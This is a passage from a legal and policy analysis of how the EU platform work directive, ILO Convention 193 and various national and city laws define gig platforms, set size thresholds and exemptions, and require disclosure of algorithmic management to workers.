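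### Sites that list, rent or resell

Recital 20 excludes sites that merely help service providers reach customers "without any further involvement", for example by advertising offers or displaying who is available in an area. A page listing the names and phone numbers of 60 cleaners is therefore not a platform, but taking bookings, collecting the money and removing cleaners after complaints clearly counts as further involvement.

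A site that only ranks the cleaners is harder to classify. Ranking can be a decision about access to work, but the directive regulates that decision only if the site is a platform. A site that collects customers' ratings and ranks cleaners by a score based on them arguably does more than display who is available. One that lists cleaners by distance from the customer has a stronger case for the exemption.

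Article 2(2) excludes services whose primary purpose is to exploit or share assets, such as short-term lets, and services through which non-professionals resell goods. A ride-hailing company couldn't rely on the asset exclusion by arguing that drivers share their cars, because passengers pay for a trip and the recital lists passenger transport among the kinds of work the directive covers. The exclusion depends on the purpose of each service, so a holiday-letting company that also lets hosts book cleaners could count as a platform for its cleaning service.

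Recital 20 also excludes firms that organise volunteers from the definition, but this adds little because Article 2 already requires that the work be paid.

### The circle in the definition

Under the directive, a firm is a platform only if it uses an automated monitoring or decision-making system, so its status depends partly on whether its practices count as algorithmic management. Read literally, the definitions are circular, because the directive defines those systems by what they do to "persons performing platform work" and defines platform work as work organised through a digital labour platform.

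The definitions alone don't settle whether a courier company that tracks its riders through their phones is a platform. The answer depends on whether the tracker is a monitoring system, which depends on whether the riders perform platform work, which depends on whether the company is a platform, so either answer is consistent with the definitions.

A court can resolve this circularity, which is a drafting flaw, by first applying the other three conditions to identify the people whose paid work the firm organises at customers' request. It can then ask whether software monitors those people or supports significant decisions about them. Recital 19 favours this order, since it describes platforms as using automated systems to organise work "performed by individuals", a phrase that doesn't assume the firm is a platform. The opposite order would let even the largest delivery apps avoid disclosure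 by denying that they are platforms.

Whether a firm counts as a platform still depends on its practices. A firm qualifies most easily through monitoring, since one map of riders' positions or one star rating is enough. It must then disclose its automated decisions too, and the directive's other rules apply to it, including the presumption of employment. Few app-based firms can claim they don't monitor workers, since even logging when a courier taps "delivered" records activity at work.

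### Firms that remove their software or deny having any

If the courier company replaces its assignment software with human dispatchers but keeps the map, it is still a platform. It must explain what the map records but not how the dispatchers assign work. If it also gives up the map, the ratings and the delivery log, it is no longer a platform.

This is harmless for disclosure, because the company has no automated system left to explain. But the riders also lose the presumption of employment. Even if a dispatcher controls them by phone more tightly than an app did, they would have to prove their status under their country's ordinary employment law.

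A company that replaces its software with human dispatchers is still a platform until the software is gone, so it must inform riders before any change to the organisation of their work. If it employs riders, it must also consult their representatives on decisions likely to lead to "substantial changes" in the use of its systems, which should include a decision to abandon them. The cost of dispatchers will deter larger firms. If one dispatcher can handle 40 jobs an hour, a company with 2,000 jobs in its busiest hour needs 50 dispatchers.

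It is easier for a firm to deny using automated systems than to remove them. Riders see the app but not what happens behind it, and the directive does not presume that a firm is a platform. The presumption of employment does not help riders here, because it applies only to firms that are platforms. Recital 63 calls for courts to be able to order evidence from "the digital labour platform", which the firm denies being. National laws should make clear that courts can also order evidence to decide whether a firm is a platform.

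Riders can also use data protection law, which entitles them to the personal data that any firm holds about them. A log of their positions would show that the company monitors them, even if a supplier ran the tracker.

### How Convention 193 defines a platform

Article 1 of Convention 193 covers a company, or an individual where national law allows, that "organizes and/or facilitates" paid work through digital technologies, "using automated decision-making systems". It matches the directive only in requiring that someone has requested the service and in allowing the work to be online or in a particular place.

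| Element | EU directive | Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's role | Organises work, with a significant role in matching | Organises or facilitates work |
| Importance of the work to the service | Necessary and essential | No condition |
| Software | Monitoring or decision-making | Decision-making |
| Effect of automated decisions | Significant, if the firm doesn't monitor | No condition |
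| Exclusions in the definition | Sharing assets; resale by non-professionals | None, though countries may exclude limited categories |

The word "facilitates" is broad enough to cover a website of job advertisements, but De Stefano writes that the record of the negotiations supports excluding digital noticeboards, classified-ad sites and job boards. On this reading, the core definition excludes a site that lets people post advertisements but does not structure the work, payment, matching, ratings, ranking, access or the service itself.

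The reading is more credible because De Stefano assisted the workers' side, which had reason to want a wider definition. The negotiators also spent much of their time on this part of the text, and according to OnLabor, the first round in 2025 produced little beyond definitions and scope. Still, negotiating records carry less weight than a treaty's wording, and De Stefano's list doesn't settle how many of these functions a site must perform before it counts. A board that lists advertisements in the order people posted them isn't covered whatever the number, since it uses no automated decision-making about anyone.

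The convention's software test is narrower than the directive's. Article 13 of the convention refers to systems that "monitor or evaluate work" as well as systems that generate decisions, but Article 1 mentions only decision-making. This suggests that monitoring alone does not make a firm a platform. The courier company with human dispatchers and a map would then be a platform under the directive but not under the convention, and the convention's rules on pay, safety, social security and disclosure would not cover its riders. Article 13 would also, oddly, require a firm to disclose its monitoring only if it automated decisions as well.

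The gap may be small in practice. A company that tracks its riders will often pay them by the distance it records, and software that calculates the pay for each job makes a decision in most ordinary senses. Ratifying countries can narrow the gap further by counting software that supports a human decision. Otherwise, a company whose dispatchers confirm every job could argue that it is not a platform.

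### Fleet companies and other intermediaries

Some people work for a platform without having a contract with it. A fleet company, for example, may sign an agreement with a delivery app and then hire 30 riders to carry the app's orders. The directive and the convention define an intermediary in similar terms, as a firm that has contracts with both the platform and the worker, or that belongs to a chain of subcontractors between them.

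Under Article 3 of the directive, workers who contract with an intermediary must have the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform directly. Countries must create mechanisms to ensure this, including, where appropriate, joint and several liability, which lets a worker claim a whole debt from either the platform or the intermediary.

Joint liability works well for unpaid wages but badly for disclosure, because the fleet company can't explain a formula it has never seen and the app may know nothing about the fleet company's rota. The directive solves the first of these problems. Its definition of platform work includes people whose contract is with an intermediary, so the app must give fleet riders the same account of its software as it gives everyone else.

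A fleet company may also use its own software to manage riders, for example by scoring them and giving the best shifts to those with the highest scores. Article 9 binds only platforms, and the fleet company may not be one, for instance if it deals with the app company by phone and on paper. But a rider with a direct contract with the app company would be entitled to know how the software allots shifts, so equal protection should give fleet riders the same information. The simplest national rule would require whichever firm runs a system to explain it, and hold the app company responsible if the fleet company fails to do so.

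Convention 193 leaves more to governments than the directive does. Where a country permits intermediaries, Article 24(3) requires it to divide responsibilities between them and the platforms to ensure compliance. The convention has no equivalent of the directive's rule on equal protection. If a government placed the whole disclosure duty on fleet companies, riders would have to seek explanations from firms that don't know the answers, which would be hard to reconcile with the aim of compliance.

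### Microtask sites that are their own customers

Microtask sites, also called crowdwork platforms, split a large job into small tasks, such as tagging photographs, that many people complete online. Their customers are usually other businesses, so the sites meet the condition on requests.

A software company that needs two million photographs tagged might build its own site and pay 5,000 people for each photograph they tag. With no outside customer, the company could argue that its service has no recipient. But under Recital 19, the recipient may be the platform itself or another company in the same group. This is consistent with Article 2, which does not require the recipient to be an outsider. Convention 193 refers to a "recipient or requestor" but doesn't address whether that can be the platform itself or a company in its group.

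Protection also depends on where the tagger works. The directive protects a tagger in Portugal who works for an American site, but not one in Kenya who works for a Portuguese site. Under the convention, the Kenyan tagger's protection would depend on whether Kenya ratified it.

Even if a firm can be its own customer, a supermarket does not become a platform by asking a cashier to work, because Recital 20 refers to individuals who are available for a specific task and a cashier is available for a shift. That distinction is less clear for an employee who works from home and takes support tickets one at a time from a queue that software has sorted, since that employee's working day looks much like the tagger's.

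### The case for duties on all employers

Warehouses and offices use many of the same systems as platforms. Recital 8 of the directive describes these systems as used "in businesses" generally and gives platforms as a particular example.

The article on Convention 193 that Wolters Kluwer published in 2026 argues from this overlap that workers in any kind of firm need an explanation when an automated system materially shapes a decision about their access to work, pay, discipline or job, and they know little about the criteria. It draws on the legal scholar Guy Davidov, who holds that labour protections should follow the vulnerabilities they exist to address. The article proposes the convention's rules on explanation and human review as a benchmark for employers that aren't platforms, without claiming that the convention binds them.

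One precedent is the ILO's 2011 convention on domestic workers, which adapted labour rights to one sector. Later ILO standards on informal work and on violence and harassment took up some of the same concerns for workers generally.

Existing general laws leave gaps. In the EU, data protection law focuses on decisions that software makes alone. The EU's AI Act treats several uses of AI in employment as high-risk and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it does not give every worker the convention's sequence of explanation, challenge and review. The directive's rules on algorithmic management could serve as a model for wider legislation. Contributors to the Wolters Kluwer blog discussed this idea before the convention.

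American workers have fewer protections. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt, who directs a technology and work programme at the University of California, Berkeley, says there are "literally no rules of the road" for employers' electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. This overstates the gap in California, where rules against discrimination by automated employment systems took effect in October 2025. But those rules don't require employers to tell warehouse workers how software sets their pace.

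A disclosure duty that applied to any firm using algorithmic management would also avoid disputes over which firms are platforms. The courier company would gain nothing by denying that it was a platform, and a taxi office would owe its drivers the same explanation as a ride-hailing app with the same software. One of the directive's stated aims is a level playing field between platforms and offline firms.

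### The case for rules specific to platforms

Platform workers depend on software more than most employees. A cashier who loses her Saturday shift can ask the shift manager why, whereas a courier who stops receiving offers may have only the app to turn to. The Wolters Kluwer article accepts that this dependence justified urgent rules for one sector, since ratings, automated allocation and account deactivation are central to how platforms operate. The preamble to Convention 193 gives a similar reason, that the "specificities" of platform work make specific standards desirable.

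Many employees can also challenge a dismissal, and EU law gives their representatives a general right to information and consultation. Self-employed couriers often have neither protection. The legal scholar David Cabrelli, whom the Wolters Kluwer article cites as a caution, argues that labour law rests on several justifications, not on a single kind of vulnerability. Differences in what a system does, how serious its effects are and what appeals already exist may therefore justify different thresholds or remedies.

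Covering fewer firms also makes it possible to demand more of each one. The law can reasonably ask a delivery app for the relative importance of each main factor in its allocation software, because allocation is much of what the app sells. A dental practice that bought a rota program would struggle to answer the same question, and its staff could ask whoever approves the rota. If every firm had to send notices about every tool, workers might stop reading them. In Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026), Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents employees, doubts that such notices protect people much when AI is everywhere, but thinks the accumulated information could eventually expose firms that discriminate.

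Broad disclosure duties are hard to pass and keep. Italy narrowed its duty within a year to cover only fully automated systems. In 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 7, which would have required employers to notify workers of automated decision systems. According to HR Dive, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a later proposal to make employers disclose their use of AI died in committee in 2026, although unions plan to revive it.

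### Whether general AI laws cover gig workers

A law that covers all employers can reach more firms than the directive and still miss self-employed gig workers, as Colorado's does. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to all organisations that let software materially influence important decisions about people, including on pay. These organisations must give notice beforehand and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. People can also request corrections to their data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

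For work, however, the act covers only employment "that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". The employment law firm Littler concludes that it doesn't apply to decisions about independent contractors. Drivers who claim they are really employees could invoke the words "may create", but they would first have to argue about their status.

Governor Polis cited this act when he vetoed the ban on individualised pay, but it probably gives no transparency to the self-employed drivers whom the ban would have protected. Colorado's 2024 ride-hailing law applies to only one kind of platform, but it covers drivers whether or not they are employees.

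California's position is less clear. Senate Bill 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) sets out the duties, which apply from July 2027 to employers of any size. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the worker and, on request, describe the data about them that the system used.

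The June version of the bill defined workers to include independent contractors who provide services "to, or through, a business", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Lawyers writing on Mondaq concluded that gig platforms would have to comply. But in the bill summary published by CalMatters, the right to a description of the data belongs to "an employee", and CDF Labor Law's September account of the bill that the legislature passed does not mention contractors. Even if the law covers contractors, a platform could argue that closing an account is neither discipline nor dismissal.

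The other three laws offer gig workers little information about how software manages them, as the summary by Xinhua makes clear.

| Law | What it regulates | Self-employed gig workers |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Software that materially influences important decisions | Probably not covered |
| California Senate Bill 947 | Automated discipline and dismissal | Doubtful |
| California Senate Bill 951 | Notices of mass layoffs, relocations or closures caused by AI | Unlikely, since it adds to existing notices for employees |
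| California Assembly Bill 1883 | Surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data | Unclear; restricts surveillance but does not require firms to explain pay or allocation |
| California Assembly Bill 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Little use to couriers, who rarely have a workplace |

Lawmakers can draft a general law that includes the self-employed, but business groups resist it. Law360 reported that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce criticized Senate Bill 7 in 2025 for treating contractors like employees, which it called "a troubling precedent". The coalition argued that the bill would make contractors harder and more expensive for small businesses to use. Colorado's vetoed pay bill also included the self-employed by covering anyone who works for another person's benefit. A disclosure law with that definition would give a supermarket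 cashier and a delivery-app courier the same right to an explanation, and nobody would have to decide whether either firm was a platform.

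## Sector lists, size thresholds and exemptions

Lawmakers who don't want to cover every employer can name specific sectors, set a minimum firm size, or write a general definition of a platform, as in the EU directive and Convention 193. Some laws combine these methods.

### What each method gets wrong

A general definition covers new kinds of work without amendment. The EU directive, for example, applies to a new dog-walking app from the first walk its software assigns. Marginal cases are uncertain, however, and a taxi office with dispatch software or a site that only ranks cleaners could dispute its status for years. The definition can also cover firms that look nothing like a delivery app, such as a plumbing company that uses software to assign online bookings to its ten employed plumbers.

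A list of sectors is easier to apply, because a courier knows whether she delivers food. But a list covers only the trades that worried lawmakers when they wrote it. An app that sends out cleaners may use the same assignment software as a delivery app without having to disclose anything to its workers. Separate laws for each sector can also require different disclosures. Colorado's 2024 laws, for example, require companies to tell ride-hailing drivers what the customer paid, but don't require this for couriers.

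A size threshold spares firms that can't afford a legal department, but a courier who loses her account on an app with 40 couriers needs an explanation as much as one at Uber. The threshold also gives firms just under it a reason to stay below it.

Whether a size threshold covers a firm also depends on what it counts. Suppose an app delivers 20,000 orders a month, each worth €25, and keeps €5 from each. Its customers spend €6 million a year, but its own fees come to €1.2 million. A €3 million threshold would cover the app if it applied to sales but exempt it if it applied to fees. Jobs can also be counted in different ways. If half of the orders travel in pairs, the 20,000 orders make only 15,000 trips. Neither money nor job counts measure how many people the software manages, which is the best argument for counting workers.

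### Laws that name sectors

Ontario's Digital Platform Workers' Rights Act covers ride-hailing, delivery and courier work offered through a digital platform, and the provincial government can add other services by regulation. The act has no size threshold. Operators must tell workers which factors determine who is offered work, how they apply those factors, whether they use a rating system, and what the consequences of a poor rating are. The EU directive requires similar disclosures, but also the relative importance of each factor.

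The Indian state of Karnataka uses a much longer list. The schedule of services in its 2025 act on gig workers' social security and welfare ranges from ride-hailing and food delivery to healthcare and media. The schedule is long enough to work almost like a general definition, but a firm can still argue about which heading it belongs under. The act's main purpose is to finance a welfare fund through a fee on platforms' payments to workers. It also requires platforms to tell workers how to obtain information about automated systems that affect their working conditions, including fares, earnings and customer feedback, but workers have to request that information themselves.

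Singapore's Platform Workers Act covers ride-hailing and delivery operators that exercise management control over their workers. It deals with retirement savings, compensation for injuries and collective representation, but it imposes no general duty to explain how software allocates jobs or sets pay. A firm can therefore be covered by a gig-work law without having to disclose its algorithms.

New York City started with restaurant deliveries. Its definition of a third-party food delivery service covers only apps that serve at least 20 separately owned restaurants, however many couriers they have. The city's 2021 laws for food couriers left out grocery couriers, although they may work on the same streets and receive offers through similar apps. A general definition would have included them. The city council extended protections to grocery apps in 2025, over the mayor's veto.

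Spain's 2021 law, often called the Rider Law, presumes that people who deliver goods for a platform are employees if the platform directs and controls them. It also amended the general labour code to require every company to tell its employees' representatives the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or artificial intelligence system that affects decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job. This duty covers a bank that sorts job applications by software as well as a delivery app.

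The Spanish disclosure rule has no size threshold, but in practice it depends on size because the information goes to employee representatives. Workplaces can elect a works council once they have 50 employees, and staff delegates once they have 11, or six if a majority wants them, so a firm with five employees has nobody to inform. Because the representatives speak only for employees, a self-employed translator does not benefit from the rule, even on a large site.

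### Seattle's 250 workers

Seattle has the most detailed size threshold of these places. Its minimum payment ordinance took effect on 13 January 2024 and covers companies that use online applications to connect workers with jobs ("network companies") if they contract with at least 250 workers worldwide. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance Questions and Answers* (2025) explains how the city applies it.

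Besides meeting the size threshold, a company must do at least one of three things, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' fact sheet *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment*: set the pay for each offer, monitor workers' mileage or time, or let workers contact customers only after accepting an offer. Like the EU directive, the ordinance uses a firm's practices to decide whether the firm is covered, but it counts those practices whether or not software carries them out.

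The ordinance then exempts ride-hailing companies, taxi associations, and firms that only schedule appointments or process payments. It also exempts firms that deal only in wholly digital services, creative work, sales or rentals, or services that need a licence to practise law or medicine. Someone who tags photographs online therefore has no rights under the ordinance, even if the site has 100,000 workers.

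The exemption for "marketplace network companies" is harder to apply. These companies mainly handle jobs booked at least two hours ahead, let customers and workers exchange information before a worker accepts, let workers set their own rates, don't monitor work by mileage or time, and don't mainly provide delivery. "Mainly" means at least 65% of the company's offers in Seattle in the previous calendar year. If 650 of a site's 1,000 Seattle offers met the description, the site would be exempt for all its jobs, so a worker who took one of the other 350 would have no rights under the ordinance.

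The city council left marketplaces out of the original bill but said it intended to consider rules for them by August 2023, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The city's July 2025 guidance still lists them as exempt.

Covered companies must give workers information about each offer before they decide on it, a receipt afterwards, and weekly payment information. These duties mostly concern individual jobs, not the rules the software follows. But the ordinance also bans companies from penalising workers for refusing offers or limiting their availability, so couriers it protects have less need to know how much refusals count against them than couriers whose law only requires disclosure.

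Companies must also send records to the city every quarter. Those with at least 1,000 employees worldwide had to start on 31 January 2025 and the rest by 31 July, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance* page. This second size threshold affects only the start date.

A separate Seattle ordinance on deactivation has been in force since 1 January 2025. Before closing most accounts, a company must notify the worker and provide the records that support the decision. The notice must include the reasons, the policy the worker allegedly broke, and how to challenge the decision, according to Mondaq's *Additional Protections for Seattle App-Based Workers*. These disclosures explain a single decision to the affected worker, whether software or a person made it.

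Uber and Instacart challenged the deactivation ordinance as a restriction on their free speech. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to block the law while the case continues, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The companies then asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the city was opposing that request in June, according to *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* (Morse, 2026). The ruling leaves the ordinance in effect but doesn't settle whether it is constitutional.

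| Law | Covered firms | Information they must give | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, minimum payment | At least 250 workers worldwide, plus a test of practices; ride-hailing, marketplaces and others exempt | Details of each offer, a receipt and weekly payment information | In force since 13 January 2024 |
| Seattle, deactivation | App companies with at least 250 workers worldwide | Reasons for closing an account, supporting records and how to appeal | In force since 1 January 2025; court challenge continuing in June 2026 |
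| New York City, delivery rules | Food delivery apps serving at least 20 separately owned restaurants; grocery apps added later | Pick-up address, estimated time and distance, pay and tip before each trip | Courier rules in force since 2022; grocery rules since January 2026 |
| Ontario, Digital Platform Workers' Rights Act | Ride-hailing, delivery and courier platforms of any size | How pay is calculated, factors in offering work, ratings and their consequences | In force since 1 July 2025 |
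| Karnataka, 2025 gig worker act | Platforms in a long schedule of services | How to obtain information on automated systems affecting working conditions | In force since 2025 |
| Singapore, Platform Workers Act | Ride-hailing and delivery operators with management control | No general duty to explain algorithms | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| Spain, 2021 law | Delivery platforms for the presumption of employment; all companies with employee representatives for disclosure | Parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms, given to representatives | In force since 2021 |

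### Counting a firm with 240 active and 900 registered workers

Suppose a delivery firm has 900 people with accounts, of whom 240 complete a paid delivery in an average week. A law with a threshold of 250 would cover the firm if it counted accounts, but not if it counted active workers.

Seattle counts active workers by averaging the number of people who worked for pay in each calendar week of the previous year, ignoring weeks in which nobody worked. A new company uses its first 90 days of business instead. The invented firm would be exempt with an average of 240.

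The number of accounts would be a poor measure of a firm's size. Many of the other 660 people may have found another job, or signed up and never made a delivery. The firm could also get below the size threshold by deleting dormant accounts, which would hurt a student who rides only in the summer.

But counting only active workers is a particular weakness in a disclosure law. Some of the 660 may be inactive because the software rarely offers them work. If the firm ranks couriers by their past refusals and sends nothing to those at the bottom, those couriers drop out of the count, so the firm appears smaller as its software excludes more people.

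The number of "active" workers also depends on the period counted. The same firm might have 240 couriers at work in a typical week, 450 in a typical month and 800 over a year, because many of them ride only occasionally. The weekly figure is closest to the size of the operation the firm has to run, while the yearly figure is closer to the number of people its software has affected.

Seasonal work can distort an average. If the firm has 200 couriers for 40 weeks and 400 for the other 12, its average is 246, so it stays exempt despite managing 400 people at its peak. Using the busiest quarter would solve this, since 12 weeks at 400 and one at 200 average 385. Under Seattle's rule on empty weeks, an app that works only in a ski resort, with 300 couriers for 20 weeks a year, has an average of 300, compared with 115 over all 52 weeks.

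Whether to count local or worldwide workers depends on the purpose of the threshold. If the purpose is to spare firms that can't afford the work, a worldwide count is better. A company with 5,000 couriers elsewhere and 30 in one town has already had to write down how its software works and can easily give the same document to the 30, but a local count would exempt it. The worldwide count does have one odd result. If the invented firm hired 15 couriers in a second city, its total would rise to 255 and its couriers in the first city would gain rights, although their work hadn't changed.

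A firm could also stay under a size threshold by splitting into two companies with 120 couriers each, or by opening each new city under a new company. Seattle prevents this by counting together the workers of a chain, an integrated enterprise or a franchise network, as Fisher Phillips explains.

The case for any exemption rests on cost. Suppose it costs €6,000 to describe an allocation system properly. That is €25 for each of the invented firm's 240 active couriers, but €1.20 each for a company with 5,000. However, a small firm often has simpler software or rents it from a supplier, which can write one description for all its customers. The cost argument is stronger for recurring duties, such as quarterly reports, than for a document the firm writes once and updates when the system changes. A reasonable law would therefore require firms of any size to tell workers how the software treats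 them, and would apply a size threshold only to reports to the authorities.

### How size matters in the EU directive

The EU directive roughly follows this division. Article 9, on disclosure, has no exemption for small firms, so a platform with six couriers owes them the same kinds of information as Uber owes its drivers. The invented firm has the same duty whether it has 240 or 900 couriers.

Under Recital 70, governments should avoid unnecessary burdens on small and medium-sized enterprises and pay particular attention to the smallest. Governments still can't exempt these firms from Article 9, because the directive applies to all platforms that organise work in the EU. They could instead publish a standard form, or model answers for common types of dispatch software.

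Size matters more for the information that platforms must give authorities and representatives under Article 17. This information includes the number of people working through the platform, their status, the general terms and conditions, and the intermediaries the platform uses. Platforms must provide average hours and income only on request. They must normally update the information at least every six months, and the terms and conditions whenever these change in substance. Article 17(4) lets governments accept yearly updates from small and medium-sized platforms.

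Yearly updates can leave the authority with outdated information about a growing platform. A platform that reported 60 couriers in January might have 500 by December without having to correct the figure. It could also wait until the following January to send the authority terms it changed in February. It would still have to tell its couriers beforehand about changes that affect their working conditions, because Article 9 has no such relaxation.

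The directive doesn't define small and medium-sized enterprises. Under the European Commission's usual definition, they have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. Staff means employees and people in a similar position, so genuinely self-employed couriers don't count. A firm with 30 office workers and self-employed couriers therefore has a headcount of 30, however many couriers it has.

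The directive's other size rule determines when a platform must pay for an expert to advise workers' representatives. When a platform plans to introduce or substantially change an automated system, Article 13(3) lets the platform workers' representatives choose an expert if they need one to examine the plan. The platform must pay the expert's proportionate costs if it has more than 250 workers in the country concerned. On smaller platforms, the representatives can still use an expert but may have to find the money themselves. Governments can decide how often representatives may ask for one.

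The count for this rule depends on employment status. The directive uses "platform worker" only for people who have, or legally should have, an employment relationship, and "workers" in Article 13(3) probably has a similar limit. With 30 office staff and 240 self-employed couriers, the invented firm would have 30 workers and would not have to pay for an expert. If a court decided that the couriers were employees, the firm would have 270 workers and would have to pay. A dispute about status can decide who pays for examining the software, which is often the best evidence in that dispute.

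The rule also counts workers separately in each country. A platform with 200 employed couriers in each of 20 member states would have 4,000 in total but never have to pay for an expert under this article. That is hard to justify if the purpose is to spare firms that lack the money, and a worldwide count, as in Seattle, would fit better.

### The opt-out in Convention 193

Convention 193 sets no size threshold, but Article 2(2) lets a ratifying country exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers from all or part of the convention where "special problems of a substantial nature arise". The government must first consult representative organisations of employers and workers, along with any that represent platforms and platform workers.

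The remaining paragraphs of Article 2, reprinted in Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, require the country to name the excluded categories in its first report to the ILO, give its reasons, describe its law and practice for those categories, and state the views of each organisation it consulted. It must then try, where practicable, to extend the convention to the excluded categories over time, and its later reports must specify any steps it has taken. Since the exclusions must be named in the first report, a country presumably can't add new ones later, although the article doesn't expressly forbid it.

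A government might use size as a basis for exclusion, exempting platforms with fewer than ten workers from the disclosure duty in Article 13 but applying the rest of the convention to them. It would need to show a substantial problem, and the cost of describing simple dispatch software hardly seems to be one. Exempting every platform with fewer than 250 workers would be harder to defend, because in a small country that might be nearly all of them, and the category would no longer be limited. Excluding a whole sector, such as domestic cleaning, would turn the convention's general definition into something like a sector list.

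Labour Review calls the convention's scope a win for workers. It praises the text for basing coverage on whether an app "directs or manages" a worker, but those words don't appear in the definition, which covers firms that use automated decision-making to organise or facilitate work. It also doesn't discuss the opt-out. The convention's general wording covers all platforms, as Eurofound (2026) describes it, but its actual scope will depend on what each government excludes.

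The ILO's conference adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Labour Review and the European Public Law Organization (EPLO, 2026), which was represented at the conference. Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* reports 38 abstentions and describes the eight votes against as eight countries, including the United States. However, the votes were not one per country, because each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who vote separately.

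No country appears to have ratified the convention by early December 2026. In Mauritius, union leaders met the labour minister on 7 September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions. The convention comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it can't bind anybody before December 2027.

### Which EU countries met the deadline

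Citing a survey by the news outlet EUobserver, Haász (2026) reports on the Hungarian news site 444 that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the EU directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli's count, published the day before, listed the same countries except Lithuania.

The other countries are at different stages. Haász reports that about ten more had finished consulting unions and employers or had published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries with no published draft, including Germany and Denmark. In Greece, 14 delivery workers' unions were still sending the government their demands in October, according to *Delivery workers demand stronger protections* (Simits, 2026).

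It isn't yet clear whether any of the four new laws covers more or fewer firms than the directive. Press reports have focused on employment status and on which countries missed the deadline. Littler reports that Germany plans to define a platform much as the directive does, and that the definitions remain uncertain in several other countries.

The directive sets minimum requirements, so governments have much more freedom to widen the definition than to narrow it. A country could cover delivery firms whose dispatchers use no software, closing the gap for couriers who lose the presumption of employment when a firm abandons its app. It couldn't limit its law to delivery and ride-hailing, because the directive also covers cleaners, translators and people who tag photographs.

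Spain legislated early, in 2021, but its presumption of employment covers only delivery and its disclosure rule leaves out the self-employed. Spain therefore has to extend the presumption to other platforms and give self-employed workers their own right to information. It can keep the broader disclosure rule for employers that aren't platforms.

*Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The directive bars governments from using its implementation as a reason to reduce protection in the field it covers. A government that replaced a broad national duty with the directive's narrower one would have to explain how the change complied with this rule.

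The European Commission has urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If they don't, the Commission can take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Simet and Bacciarelli cite Spain, which had to pay €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day (about €7.2 million a year) for its delay in implementing a directive on work-life balance.

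Fines go to the EU budget, not to couriers, who have to rely mainly on data protection law until their country implements the directive. The directive applies according to where the work is done, so the same platform can be required to give a courier in Vilnius a full account of its software, but a courier in Warsaw only what Polish and general EU law already require.

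## How an authority shows that a firm is covered, with four worked cases

Where a disclosure law is in force, someone still has to show that a particular firm falls under it, and the best evidence is on the firm's own servers. Part of this can be easy, because under the EU directive a firm that organises paid work at customers' request counts as a platform if it uses even one monitoring system. An inspector can see such a system at work by ordering a meal and following the courier on the map. Finding out why the software chose that courier, or whether earlier refusals affected the choice, takes evidence from inside the firm.

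### Powers to demand information

Under Article 9(4) of the European Union's directive, authorities can request a detailed account of a platform's automated systems at any time. Under Article 17, they get regular figures on the platform's workforce, broken down by how active people are, and a list of its intermediaries. They can ask follow-up questions, and the platform must give a reasoned reply. Headcounts don't show what software a platform uses, but they can help settle whether it meets a size threshold. Inspectors can use the list of intermediaries to decide which fleet companies to visit.

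Both articles rely on the firm's own account, and they bind only platforms. A firm that denies being a platform can therefore refuse to answer until someone proves that it is one.

Under Article 21, courts or competent authorities can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, but only in proceedings about the directive. The article's paragraph on confidential material mentions only courts, although Recital 63 mentions both. A labour inspectorate that wants the exact weights in a platform's formula may therefore need a court order, depending on how its country writes the rule.

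Data protection authorities have the strongest powers. Article 24 makes them responsible for enforcing most of the directive's rules on algorithmic management where personal data is involved. Their usual GDPR powers let them enter premises, examine equipment, and demand information from any organisation that handles personal data and from its suppliers. A taxi company can't refuse an inspection by arguing that it isn't a platform. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

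Article 22 of the ILO's Convention 193 requires governments to have mechanisms for enforcing their laws, but leaves them to decide what evidence inspectors may demand.

Workers and researchers can gather evidence without official powers. A firm must normally supply a worker's personal data file within a month, and a score in that file proves the firm keeps one. Researchers can record what an app sends and receives, which shows what data leaves the phone but not what the servers do with it.

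### What inspectors found at Foodinho

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has fined Foodinho twice. In July 2019, its inspectors found that besides the rider scores, the company had a second system, Jarvis, that allocated orders. The Garante noted that Foodinho had disclosed only part of how the algorithms worked. It also considered the company's poor cooperation when setting the first fine, according to a press release reposted by PogoWasRight (2021).

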